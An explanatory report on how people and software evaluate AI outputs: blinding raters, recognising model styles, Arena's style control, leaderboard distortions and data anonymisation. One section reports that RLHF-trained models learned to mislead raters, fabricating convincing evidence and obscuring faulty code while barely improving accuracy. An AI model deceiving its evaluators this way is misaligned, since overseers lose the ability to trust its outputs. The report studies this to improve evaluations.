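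Raters had much more trouble identifying the source in *Assessment of Large Language Model Performance on Medical School Essay-Style Concept Appraisal* (Mehta, Haddad and colleagues, 2025). Ten expert assessors each graded the answers to one essay question, usually five by medical students and two by Bing Chat, a GPT-4 chatbot. They did not know that AI had written some of the answers until they had finished grading. When asked afterwards who had written each answer, they were right about 36 of 68 (53 per cent). They recognised 27 of the 48 student answers and 9 of the 20 AI answers. An assessor who attributed every answer to a student would have been right 71 per cent of the time.

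Individual assessors differed widely from the average. One was right about all seven answers, and another was wrong about all seven despite using AI-detection tools. The second assessor had separated the AI answers from the students' perfectly but labelled the two groups the wrong way round. That separation may have been luck, since someone guessing at random would get all seven right or all seven wrong about once in 64 attempts. The assessors most often gave "writing style" as the reason for their guesses, but it was evidently an unreliable clue here.

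The two panels may have performed so differently for several reasons. The people using Bing Chat refined their prompts until the answers met the school's standards, whereas Krichevsky and colleagues entered each question unchanged and set no length limit. A chatbot's usual style is also probably closer to a student essay than to a busy physician's note to a colleague. Both chatbots are now several generations old, so neither study shows how well raters would recognise a current one.

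### What software can recognise

Software can show how much evidence of the source remains in a text, whether or not human raters notice it. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, on 10,000 answers from each of five chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. They then removed different kinds of information from the answers to see which kinds the classifier needed. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

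| What the classifier had to work with | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The full answer | 97.1% |
| The words, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Only the formatting, such as headings, lists and bold type | 73.1% |
| The letters in random order | 39.1% |

Each chatbot had characteristic words and phrases. ChatGPT often used "certainly" and "overall", while Claude used "according to" and "based on". Formatting alone was also a strong clue to the source. This is a concern for evaluations like the lumbar fusion study, whose uniform template kept the models' own lists and headings.

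That classifier needed thousands of examples. By late 2026, general-purpose AI models could recognise a text's source without special training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, had 34 models from 11 AI labs write stories, news articles and opinion pieces. They showed the texts one at a time to five models and asked which model had written each. The five had no web access and no list of candidates.

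| Model guessing the source | Right lab, for texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Right lab, for texts from the other eight labs | Exact model, for all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The best three named the right lab for about 98 per cent or more of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They rarely named the exact model, and usually gave an older one from the same lab. Fable 5.2 identified the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. It should therefore be easier to hide which of two Claude versions wrote an answer than to hide whether Claude or Gemini wrote it. But versions of one model can also differ noticeably. Sun and colleagues' classifier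 picked the right one of four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 59.8 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance.

The 98 per cent figure does not mean a verdict of "Claude" is right 98 per cent of the time, because the best three models also attributed many other labs' texts to Claude. They did so for at least 89 per cent of the texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Desai and colleagues note that this is consistent with reports that Moonshot trained its models on Claude's outputs.

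Some of the clues in the models' output would be hard for a person to spot, such as the spaces Claude puts around dashes in news articles and Gemini's mix of curly and straight quotation marks. Others were easier to see, such as how often GPT hedges its claims and Gemini uses clichés. The same models could also often name the human author of an unsigned text.

These results matter for evaluations that use LLM judges, since a judge may recognise a lab whose name the researchers have hidden. This could be one reason the judges in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* still favoured their own models' answers when they saw no names. However, a judge could also prefer its own style without identifying it.

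Models can also be identified on public leaderboards, where people vote on pairs of unlabelled outputs. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, identified the model behind a Chatbot Arena reply with more than 95 per cent accuracy. *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* (Naseh, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports about 91 per cent accuracy for pictures made by 22 image models from 280 prompts, compared with less than 5 per cent by chance. Someone who can identify the models can vote for a favourite regardless of quality, which would make the ranking less trustworthy. Huang and colleagues worked with Chatbot Arena's developers to strengthen its defences. Neither study measured how often ordinary voters recognise a model.

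### Measuring whether raters can tell

To find out whether blinding worked, researchers can ask raters to guess the source of each output and let them answer "don't know". Clinical trials have long asked patients and doctors a similar question about who received the real treatment. Bang's blinding index, from 2004, summarises the guesses for one group:

index = (correct guesses − incorrect guesses) / all responses

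The index runs from −1, when every guess is wrong, to 1, when every guess is right. It is 0 when right and wrong guesses are equally common. Suppose one of the clinic's nurses guesses which chatbot wrote each of chatbot A's 100 answers. The nurse gets 60 right and 20 wrong, and says "don't know" for the other 20, so the index is (60 − 20) / 100, or 0.40.

The "don't know" responses count in the total, so they pull the index towards 0. If the clinic left them out, the index would be 40 / 80, or 0.50. These responses can be hard to interpret because people may say "don't know" out of caution even when they have a suspicion, as *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes* (2012) points out in discussing trials with imperfect blinding. Researchers can ask these people for a best guess, as one trial of cholesterol drugs did.

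Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, list 0.2 and 0.3 as common limits for successful blinding, but call them ad hoc and advise against relying on them too heavily. They recommend reporting the index with a confidence interval. For a small panel of raters, the usual interval would probably be too narrow, because 100 guesses by one nurse are not independent.

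For Krichevsky and colleagues' raters, the index for ChatGPT's answers is 0.97 or more. For Mehta and colleagues' assessors, it is −0.10 for the AI answers and 0.13 for the students'. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues also give figures for a trial in which cardiologists reviewed initial interpretations by either an AI or a sonographer, a specialist in ultrasound scans. For the AI's interpretations, the cardiologists guessed correctly 557 times, guessed incorrectly 427 times and said "don't know" 756 times, which gives an index of 0.07. The index for the sonographers' interpretations was 0.09. Blinding may have worked better in this trial because such interpretations leave less room for personal style than essays do.

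Researchers need the index for both sources. If the nurse also attributes 60 of chatbot B's answers to A, identifies 20 correctly and says "don't know" for 20, the index for B is −0.40. The nurse cannot tell the chatbots apart but says "A" more often. Similarly, in an acupuncture trial that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues discuss, 19 of the 21 patients who had the sham treatment thought it was real. All 42 patients who had real acupuncture guessed correctly, which gives an index of 1 and, on its own, looks like a complete failure of blinding.

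*A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* (2024) criticises Bang's formula for assuming that people with no information would choose each option equally often. Adding the two indices together largely avoids this problem. For the nurse who says "A" too often, the sum is 0. If the nurse had been right about 60 answers from each chatbot and wrong about 20, the sum would be 0.80.

Guesses unrelated to the true source should do little harm to a comparison. If a nurse gives an extra half point to any answer that seems to be from chatbot A, but guesses at random, both chatbots' averages will rise by about the same amount. The comparison becomes unfair when the nurse favours A and can recognise its answers.

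### Why a correct guess does not prove bias

The quality of an answer can reveal who wrote it. Similarly, patients who recover in a drug trial may correctly guess that they had the real drug because it worked. *Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?*, a 2018 analysis of acupuncture trials, calls a group "unblinded" if its blinding index is at least 0.2, but adds that the term means only that people guessed correctly more often, not that the blinding was broken.

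In the German study, ChatGPT described Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller. A specialist could have marked that answer down for the error and only then concluded that no colleague would have written it. In that case, recognising the source would not have caused the low rating. The three raters reported factual errors in 33 to 56 per cent of ChatGPT's answers and 6 to 17 per cent of the physicians'. Since the raters knew which answers were ChatGPT's, these counts may exaggerate the difference. However, the insulin error is real regardless of who reports it, so the physicians' answers probably were better. The study cannot show how much of their lead came from raters recognising ChatGPT.

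The timing of the question also matters. If the nurses guess after scoring, they may base their guesses on their scores, as people in *Beauty Is Human* tended to think their favourite picture was made by a human. If they guess before scoring, they are more likely to think about the source while they rate. Guessing afterwards seems better, provided the clinic also asks for reasons, because "it was much longer" and "it got the dose wrong" have quite different implications.

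The clinic could then compare the scores for answers the nurses recognised with the scores for those they did not. If chatbot A leads by the same margin among the unrecognised answers, recognition is unlikely to explain its lead. This test is rough because the answers nurses fail to recognise may be unusual in other ways. Randomly assigning true and false labels, as Haverals and Martin did, measures the effect of a stated source more directly.

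### Removing the style as well

If the nurses do recognise the chatbots, the clinic can try to make the answers look more alike. The least intrusive way is to give them all the same formatting. In *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology* (2025), three specialists in blood cancer rated answers from five AI models. The researchers removed the models' names, metadata and formatting, and used the same font and layout for every answer. None of the specialists reported recognising or suspecting a particular model. This is encouraging, but people may not mention a vague suspicion, so asking them to guess would be a stricter test.

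Other researchers have relied on the number of answers to hide the source. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions*, had two reviewers rate 6,600 responses from 11 models with the names hidden. The researchers acknowledge that some models may have a recognisable style but argue that the large volume made the models difficult to identify. They did not test this, and it is also plausible that the volume made identification easier, because each reviewer read about 600 responses from every model and could have learned their styles.

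Researchers can also ask the models to write in a particular way. Sun and colleagues did this with four smaller models, which their classifier normally identified 96.3 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell only to 93.0 per cent when they asked for one paragraph of at most 100 words, and to 91.4 per cent when they asked for plain text without lists or bold type. These instructions also change what the raters are judging. If a chatbot will normally give patients 300 words, the quality of its 100-word answers may not be a good guide to the advice they get.

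Rewriting the answers has a similar drawback. Sun and colleagues had another model rewrite the five chatbots' answers and trained the classifier again on the results. The classifier still identified the source of 91.4 per cent of the paraphrased answers and 91.8 per cent of those translated into Chinese. Summarising each answer in one paragraph reduced its accuracy to 58.1 per cent, but a summary leaves out details that a rater may need to assess. Lighter rewriting might be enough to hide the source from human raters, who have not trained on thousands of paraphrased answers.

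Style can also be part of the quality that a study is meant to measure. If chatbot A puts the symptoms that need an ambulance in a short list, a worried patient can find them quickly. Turning the list into a paragraph makes A harder to recognise but removes that advantage. The clinic could have one group of nurses rate the plain versions for accuracy and another rate the original versions for clarity. The clarity ratings would be less well blinded, but they would apply to the text that patients will see.

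### Not telling raters that AI is involved

In *AI in the Hot Seat* (Cicek, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), seven AI models and five early-career cardiologists described how to handle 12 emergencies during treatment for a heart attack. Another cardiologist edited the models' answers to match the physicians' style, for example by removing disclaimers and conversational filler, without changing the clinical content. The team told the 30 experienced cardiologists who rated the answers that the study would compare "the knowledge of twelve fellows" (doctors in specialist training), and did not mention AI.

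A rater who doesn't know that AI is involved has less reason to look for signs of it. Cicek and colleagues' raters could still have become suspicious, and the researchers concede that they did not test for this. Mehta and colleagues' procedure was better because they concealed the AI's involvement during grading and asked the assessors to guess afterwards. *A No-Code, Guideline-Based Custom GPT Outperforms Cardiologists in Response Quality* (2026), which evaluated a chatbot for a rare heart disease, also did not tell raters that one of each pair of answers came from an AI. Such concealment may become less effective as people come to suspect AI in any well-organised text. It also means that raters agree to take part without knowing an important fact about the study, so researchers should at least tell them afterwards.

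The editing could have influenced the result too. ChatGPT scored 87.4 out of 120, compared with an average of 80.7 for the physicians, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for its lead ran from almost 0 to 13.4 points. Even a slight improvement from editing could have made that lead statistically significant. Cicek and colleagues admit that they cannot rule out subtle changes in emphasis. Cardiologists may disagree about whether a disclaimer is filler or an appropriate warning, and the team edited only the models' answers. It would be fairer for an editor who does not know the sources to apply the same rules to every answer, and for a second person to check that the medical content is unchanged.

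### What AQAT:RoB asks researchers to check

In *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool*, Ye, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) developed a tool, AQAT:RoB, for judging the risk of bias in studies where people evaluate AI answers to medical questions. Its users rate nine possible sources of bias, including the blinding of raters, as low, high or unclear risk. Ye and colleagues ask researchers to describe how they hid the source and to provide evidence that this worked. They suggest asking raters whether they could identify the AI's answer. When a study compares several chatbots, it would also make sense to ask raters which chatbot wrote the answer.

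The tool sets no limit on how many correct guesses are acceptable. If a study gives only partial information, users should rate the risk as "unclear". That seems the right rating for Babun and Oluş's study of sedation advice, which reported no such check.

In a pilot, four physicians applied the tool to 16 studies, with two rating each study independently. Each pair's ratings were compared, and they agreed on 86.1 per cent of judgements (kappa 0.70). This is evidence that people can use the tool consistently, but the pilot did not test whether studies rated low risk produce more accurate results.

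Requiring evidence also stops researchers from benefiting by not checking. Krichevsky and colleagues asked their raters to identify the AI's answers and published an embarrassing result. If they had not asked, readers would have seen only that three blinded doctors overwhelmingly preferred the physicians' answers.

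## Which errors remain when raters are blinded and follow the guidelines?

Blinding and guidelines don't help raters notice that a fluent, confident answer is false. They only hide the maker's name and tell raters what to look for. In experiments, blinded raters missed more factual errors when answers sounded confident, and accepted more wrong answers from models trained on human ratings or a close substitute. If all the raters make the same mistakes, kappa will not reveal them.

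### Confident answers

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether tone affects how many errors raters find. The researchers instructed several language models to write authoritatively or cautiously, and in complex or simple language. One group of crowdworkers scored the answers for overall quality, a second marked errors such as false statements, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. None of the crowdworkers saw the instructions. The three researchers then labelled 300 of the 1,500 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

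The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did. The gap was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without special instructions, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. The researchers' labels are an imperfect standard because the researchers had a hypothesis to test, and they concede that the labels are "not strictly an unbiased set of ratings".

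Assertive answers also received higher quality scores (a correlation of 0.68). Confidence may have raised the scores, or good answers may sound more assertive. Answers written under the cautious instruction scored worst, but models given that instruction also refused 24 per cent of requests, compared with 3.5 per cent normally.

An overall score can hide factual errors even when nobody has manipulated the tone. In an earlier experiment with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues compared overall scores from one group of raters with errors marked by another. Refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's score the most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. The clinic could ask its nurses to score accuracy separately.

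That would help only in part, because raters struggle to judge each criterion separately. To check whether raters were paying attention, the team inserted some answers that belonged to a different question. Raters scored these lower than the answer beside them more than 97 per cent of the time, so they were evidently paying attention. But they also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in the misplaced answers, although putting a true statement under the wrong question doesn't make it false. They seem to have decided that an answer was bad and then marked faults that fitted that judgement.

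### Models that learn what raters miss

Raters' mistakes also affect models that developers train on the raters' judgements. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for outputs that people would rate highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF also makes wrong answers harder to detect.

The study used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the first task, and 10 computer science or electronics students judged the second. They saw outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct verdicts. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs.

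| Task and training signal | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, rewarded for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but raters' approval of their outputs rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points. After the training in the first row, raters' verdicts were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance.

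The raters put no less effort into checking the trained models' outputs, but the mistakes were better disguised. On the reading task, raters used the full time for both versions of the model, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs. The trained reading model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and fabricated more convincing evidence, including statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so raters relied on running a few tests of their own, which faulty programs often passed.

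Raters were probably easier to mislead because they had only three minutes for a question on a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and ten minutes for a program. The programming result is also less surprising than the others, because the team designed the reward to imitate how raters check code. But the reading models trained on ordinary human judgements. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy improved and the models misled raters far less often, which suggests that flawed reward signals caused the problem.

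The models in both studies are small or old by current standards. Newer models are right more often, so raters should meet fewer false answers, but each one may be harder to recognise. These experiments cannot show which effect is larger. Wen and colleagues' raters had practice items and a financial reason to be right, so their errors count against the hope, raised by Hosking and colleagues, that trained and well-paid raters would largely solve the problem.

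### Professionals and crowdworkers

Expertise should help raters find errors that others miss. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, tested this on translations from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual machine translation competition. They compared the competition's original ratings with three new sets. Crowdworkers and professional translators each scored segments of text from 0 to 6, while a separate group of professionals marked individual errors.

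In the error scheme, a professional translator highlights each mistake and labels its type and severity. Most major errors add 5 points and most minor ones add 1, so a lower total is better. A segment too garbled to analyse gets 25 points. The translators did not know which system had produced a translation, and each saw the systems in a different random order. The table shows the ranks of some entries, including human translations.

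| Entry | Original ratings | Crowdworkers, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, error scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human paraphrase, English to German | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| OPPO, English to German | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Human translation B, Chinese to English | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| THUNLP, Chinese to English | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| DiDi, Chinese to English | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Both groups of professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation, but the original raters ranked one human translation last in each language pair. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check, and so undervalue correct but free paraphrases.

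In the last two columns, professionals using a simple scale ranked the systems almost exactly as professionals using the detailed scheme did, so expertise probably changed the ranking more than the guidelines did. The comparison with crowdworkers is not quite fair, because three professionals rated each segment but only one crowdworker did. The detailed scheme mattered more for individual segments, where the two professional methods correlated at only about 0.5, and for separating systems of similar quality.

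It is harder to show that the professionals were right, because the paper treats the error scheme as a "platinum standard" and judges the other methods against it, without testing the scheme itself against a higher standard. The researchers chose to give major errors 5 points because this produced stable rankings that still separated the systems, not because they had measured how much each error harms a reader. But the separate group of professionals reached a similar ranking, and automatic metrics tended to match the error scheme better than they matched the original ratings.

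According to *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023), the scheme later became the usual gold standard for testing automatic translation metrics at WMT, and in 2022 the organisers had 11 professionals apply it to English–German and Chinese–English translations. The paper gives pairwise agreement from the 2021 study as about 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English. Agreement was higher than under simpler methods, but many researchers would call it moderate. The professionals' combined scores were probably more reliable than their individual ones.

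### Length and layout

Chatbot Arena, which later became LMArena and is now called Arena, has collected enough blind votes to estimate how much voters reward length and formatting. It ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each competitor a strength score and predicts wins from the difference between scores:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B))

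Two equally strong models each have a 50 per cent chance of winning. The site converts these strengths to a points scale like the one used in chess, on which a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64 per cent of the time.

In August 2024 the site introduced a correction called style control, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes. LMSYS, the group that ran the site, added terms for differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages. The calculation then estimates how much each feature helps an answer to win and how strong each model would be without that help. It measures the difference in length relative to the total:

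difference in length = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

LMSYS divided the difference in length between two answers by their combined length, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens count as nearly equal (a difference of 0.02), but answers of 20 and 40 tokens count as very different (0.33). After putting all the features on a comparable scale, LMSYS estimated a coefficient of 0.249 for length and between 0.019 and 0.031 for each formatting feature. For two equally strong models, an extra unit of length on that scale raises the chance of winning from 50 to about 56 per cent, while an extra unit of any formatting feature raises it to less than 51 per cent.

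The correction changed the ranking considerably for some models:

| Model | Rank before correction | Rank after correction |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |

The effects of length and formatting are hard to separate, because long answers tend to have more formatting. When LMSYS corrected for formatting alone, Claude 3 Opus moved up to 8th. Correcting for length alone moved it only to 14th, even though length had the larger coefficient when LMSYS corrected for both.

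The corrected ranking is not necessarily more accurate. Nobody randomly assigned lengths to the answers, so the calculation can't separate a preference for long answers from one for the useful explanations they contain. If a chatbot's answers are longer because they list the warning signs a patient should watch for, the correction may rank it too low. LMSYS acknowledged this and planned randomised trials.

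Arena has since extended style control to cover the number of emoji and the emotional tone of an answer (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*), and notes that friendlier answers may also be better. Its *FAQ* still lists style control as part of the ranking system, and Scale AI's competing leaderboard also corrects for style (*SEAL Showdown Technical Report*, 2025). In August 2025, however, Arena stopped applying the correction by default to models that search the web, because style had different effects there.

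Such corrections cover only features that someone has thought to measure. Software can detect a cheerful tone fairly easily, but flattery can consist of agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, and detecting that requires knowing the belief is mistaken. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people approved flawed answers that flattered them. In the clinic, a nurse who already believes that patients are allowed to drive after sedation could approve, without checking, a chatbot answer that says the same.

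### Order and fatigue

An answer's position can also affect whether a rater chooses it. Suppose one of the nurses has a clear preference on 60 of the 100 pairs (40 for chatbot A and 20 for B) and picks whichever answer is on the left for the other 40. If A is always on the left, it wins 80 to 20. If the staff randomise the sides, A wins by about 60 to 40. Randomising removes A's unfair advantage, but the 40 arbitrary choices still make the gap between the chatbots look smaller, because A wins only about 60% of all pairs but 67% of those where the nurse has a clear preference.

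Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports recent evidence of this bias. In March 2026 the site began turning a tenth of its ordinary chats into blind comparisons between two randomly chosen models. By May it had found that voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and also models from the same organisation as the one they had been chatting with. Voters may have recognised the organisation's style or liked an answer that continued the conversation smoothly. Arena now adjusts for both biases in the same way as it does for style, but the changelog does not give their size.

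Fatigue is harder to detect, because a tired rater still produces a score. Each professional in Freitag and colleagues' error-marking study judged roughly 7,000 or 10,000 segments, depending on the language pair. The segments were shown in different random orders, so it is unlikely that raters were consistently more tired when judging one system's translations than another's. Fatigue could still have made everyone miss more errors, which would make all the systems look better than they were without changing their ranking.

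This matters if the clinic will approve any answer that scores at least 4. It could limit session length and repeat a few early answers at the end without telling the nurses. If the repeated answers score consistently higher or lower the second time, the nurses' standards have probably shifted.

Online platforms also receive careless votes. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes filters introduced in 2025 that discard votes from people whose voting patterns are statistically unusual and limit the influence of very common prompts. These filters can remove arbitrary votes, but they cannot remove the votes of people who read carefully and were still persuaded by a false answer.

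### Blind votes and a distorted ranking

A leaderboard can mislead even if every vote is blind and honest, because companies may influence which scores appear on it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* analysed about two million comparisons on Chatbot Arena and found that some companies privately tested several unreleased versions of a model and could choose to publish only the best result. The team counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release in April 2025, and 10 from Google in the first three months of that year. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which had a stake in the outcome because its own models were on the leaderboard.

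Choosing the best of several scores rewards luck as well as quality. To show this, the team submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the site's operators. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. In a second test, two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, of about 20 points either way. This is correct, so the test does not show that the votes were faulty. But a company that publishes the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise. If it tested 27 identical copies with margins of that size, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

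The two sides disagree more sharply about the size of the effect in practice. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, but elsewhere gives a gain of about 50 points from testing 20, and the two figures are hard to reconcile. LMArena objects that the simulation depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would raise a model's win rate against an equal opponent from 50 to 51.6 per cent. It adds that the gain disappears as people vote on the released model.

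New votes remove the effect of luck, but not an advantage from suiting voters' tastes. LMArena argues that helping companies find the best version of a model is a proper use of the site. That depends on whether "best" means most accurate or most appealing to voters, and the votes do not measure accuracy separately from appeal.

Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena called it "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and faulted Meta for not making this clearer. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reported that Llama 4 fell from second to fifth place with style control switched on. Techedt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quoted a post that put the ordinary release in 32nd place. Voters may have judged the experimental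 version fairly by their own preferences, but their votes were little evidence of how good the downloadable model was.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also criticises unequal access to data. A single Google or OpenAI model appeared in as many as 34 per cent of a day's comparisons, while the highest figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3 per cent. The paper reports that training on LMArena data raised a model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience, and that the ArenaHard result does not show how people would vote because the test uses an LLM judge and 500 fixed questions.

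The platform accepted part of the criticism. It promised to state that every company may test several versions, and in September 2025 it began marking the scores of privately tested models as "preliminary" until enough people had voted after release. The paper's main recommendation was to publish every score, including those of versions a company abandons. Arena's April 2026 policy still allows companies to test multiple versions before making a model public.

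### What would show that a rating is correct?

Researchers can test raters directly by including items with known answers, which is how Wen and colleagues discovered that their raters were approving so many wrong outputs. Known answers also depend on someone's judgement, but that judgement is made under better conditions. For the reading task, three to five people with no time limit had chosen the correct answer. For the programming task, a program had to pass an average of 34 tests to count as correct, whereas raters in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4.

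Most advice to patients has no answer key, but the clinic could test its nurses by planting errors. A doctor could change the dose or remove a vital warning in 20 of the chatbots' answers, writing half of them confidently and half cautiously. If the nurses caught the errors in nine of the ten cautious answers but only five of the ten confident ones, the clinic would know that tone affected their judgement and that their approval was weak evidence of safety. Wu and Aji used deliberately flawed answers in this way in *Style Over Substance*, and found that people and LLM judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

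Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Wen and colleagues saw a similar problem with an automated detector that examines a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at recognising faulty programs from a model that researchers deliberately trained to write them, but little better than guessing on programs from their own RLHF-trained model. The clinic should therefore base its planted errors on real chatbot mistakes.

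Later outcomes can provide evidence that does not depend on a rater's impression. Examples are whether a program works in use and whether a patient who followed the advice arrives for sedation having fasted. In Ben Shitrit and colleagues' study, physicians' satisfaction had little to do with whether the references were real. The physicians could have learned more by looking the references up.

In June 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard for AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) based on signals such as whether people download the resulting files, express disapproval or ask the agent to try again. These signals also need checking. One measured how quickly an agent recovered from a failed computer command, so an agent that never failed earned no credit. In October, Arena replaced it with the number of failures per command, and it now uses an LLM judge to decide what counts as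 a failure. People may also download a file because it looks convincing and find a mistake later, so a download doesn't prove that the file is good.

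## Does anonymising the data protect the people in it?

Evaluations are usually more informative when they use real questions, but real questions often contain information about people. The German drug information study and the Israeli hospital study, for example, used questions about particular patients. Raters in other studies have read tweets, film reviews and students' essays. Companies also pay people to rate conversations between chatbots and their users, who may mention an illness, an employer or a child's name.

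Researchers often say they have anonymised the data. Removing names makes people harder to identify, but the remaining details can still single someone out. Removing those details as well can leave raters without the facts they need.

### Names, codes and combined details

Suppose a patient sends the clinic this question:

> I'm Maria Keller, 52, a driving instructor with type 2 diabetes. Should I take my tablets on the morning of my colonoscopy on 14 May?

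The staff could remove direct identifiers, details such as a name or phone number that point to one person. Or they could pseudonymise the question by replacing the name with a code such as "Patient 17". Neither step makes the question anonymous if someone can still work out who wrote it. Maria's age, job, illness and city are quasi-identifiers, details that each apply to many people but can identify one person when combined.

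Suppose the clinic is in a city of 300,000 people, where 1 in 500 is a driving instructor, 1 in 50 is aged 52 and 1 in 20 has type 2 diabetes. If these details are independent, the expected number of other people who match all three is:

300,000 × 1/500 × 1/50 × 1/20 = 0.6

There is therefore about a 55 per cent chance that nobody else in the city matches. Someone who found every match and picked one at random would pick the right person about 75 per cent of the time.

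The details may not be independent. If 1 in 10 driving instructors had diabetes, perhaps because they sit all day, the expected number of other matches would double to 1.2. A stranger would also struggle to find out who in the city has diabetes, though a colleague or neighbour might already know. Other combinations are easier to look up. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, date of birth and gender were enough to single out 87 per cent of the US population.

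### What the law counts as anonymous

The US health privacy rule, issued under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), gives hospitals two ways to de-identify a record. A hospital can remove 18 kinds of identifier, provided it does not know of a way to identify the patient from what remains. These include names, phone numbers, email addresses, medical record numbers, full-face photographs, most places smaller than a state, all dates more specific than a year, and any other unique number, characteristic or code. Alternatively, the hospital can have an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small.

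Under the checklist, the clinic would have to remove Maria's name, the city and the date of her colonoscopy. It could normally keep her age, job and diabetes diagnosis. In a state of six million people, about 12 others would match those details, rather than 0.6, which makes her much safer. But if the published study names the clinic, readers can guess the city. The rule also applies mainly to healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, so it generally does not cover what people tell a consumer chatbot.

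The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no such checklist. It defines personal data as any information relating to a person who is identifiable, directly or indirectly. Recital 26, an explanatory passage, excludes anonymous information from the regulation's scope. To decide whether a person is identifiable, an organisation has to consider every means of identification that it or someone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. Because technology changes, data that were anonymous in 2020 may not be anonymous now.

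The EU's Court of Justice clarified the position of coded data in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, without having told the writers that it would. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the court held that:

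- a personal opinion relates to the person who expresses it, so no further analysis of its content or purpose is necessary to establish that link;
- pseudonymised data are not automatically personal data for everyone, because a recipient may have no realistic way to identify the writers;
- the board's duty to inform people applied when it collected their comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify them later.

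The case concerned a parallel regulation for EU institutions, but the definition of personal data is the same. If the clinic sends coded questions to an outside rating company, the questions may not be personal data for that company. They are still personal data for the clinic, which holds the list of names and should tell patients in advance who will receive their questions. Whether they are personal data for the company also depends on the text, because the company might still be able to identify a 52-year-old driving instructor without the list.

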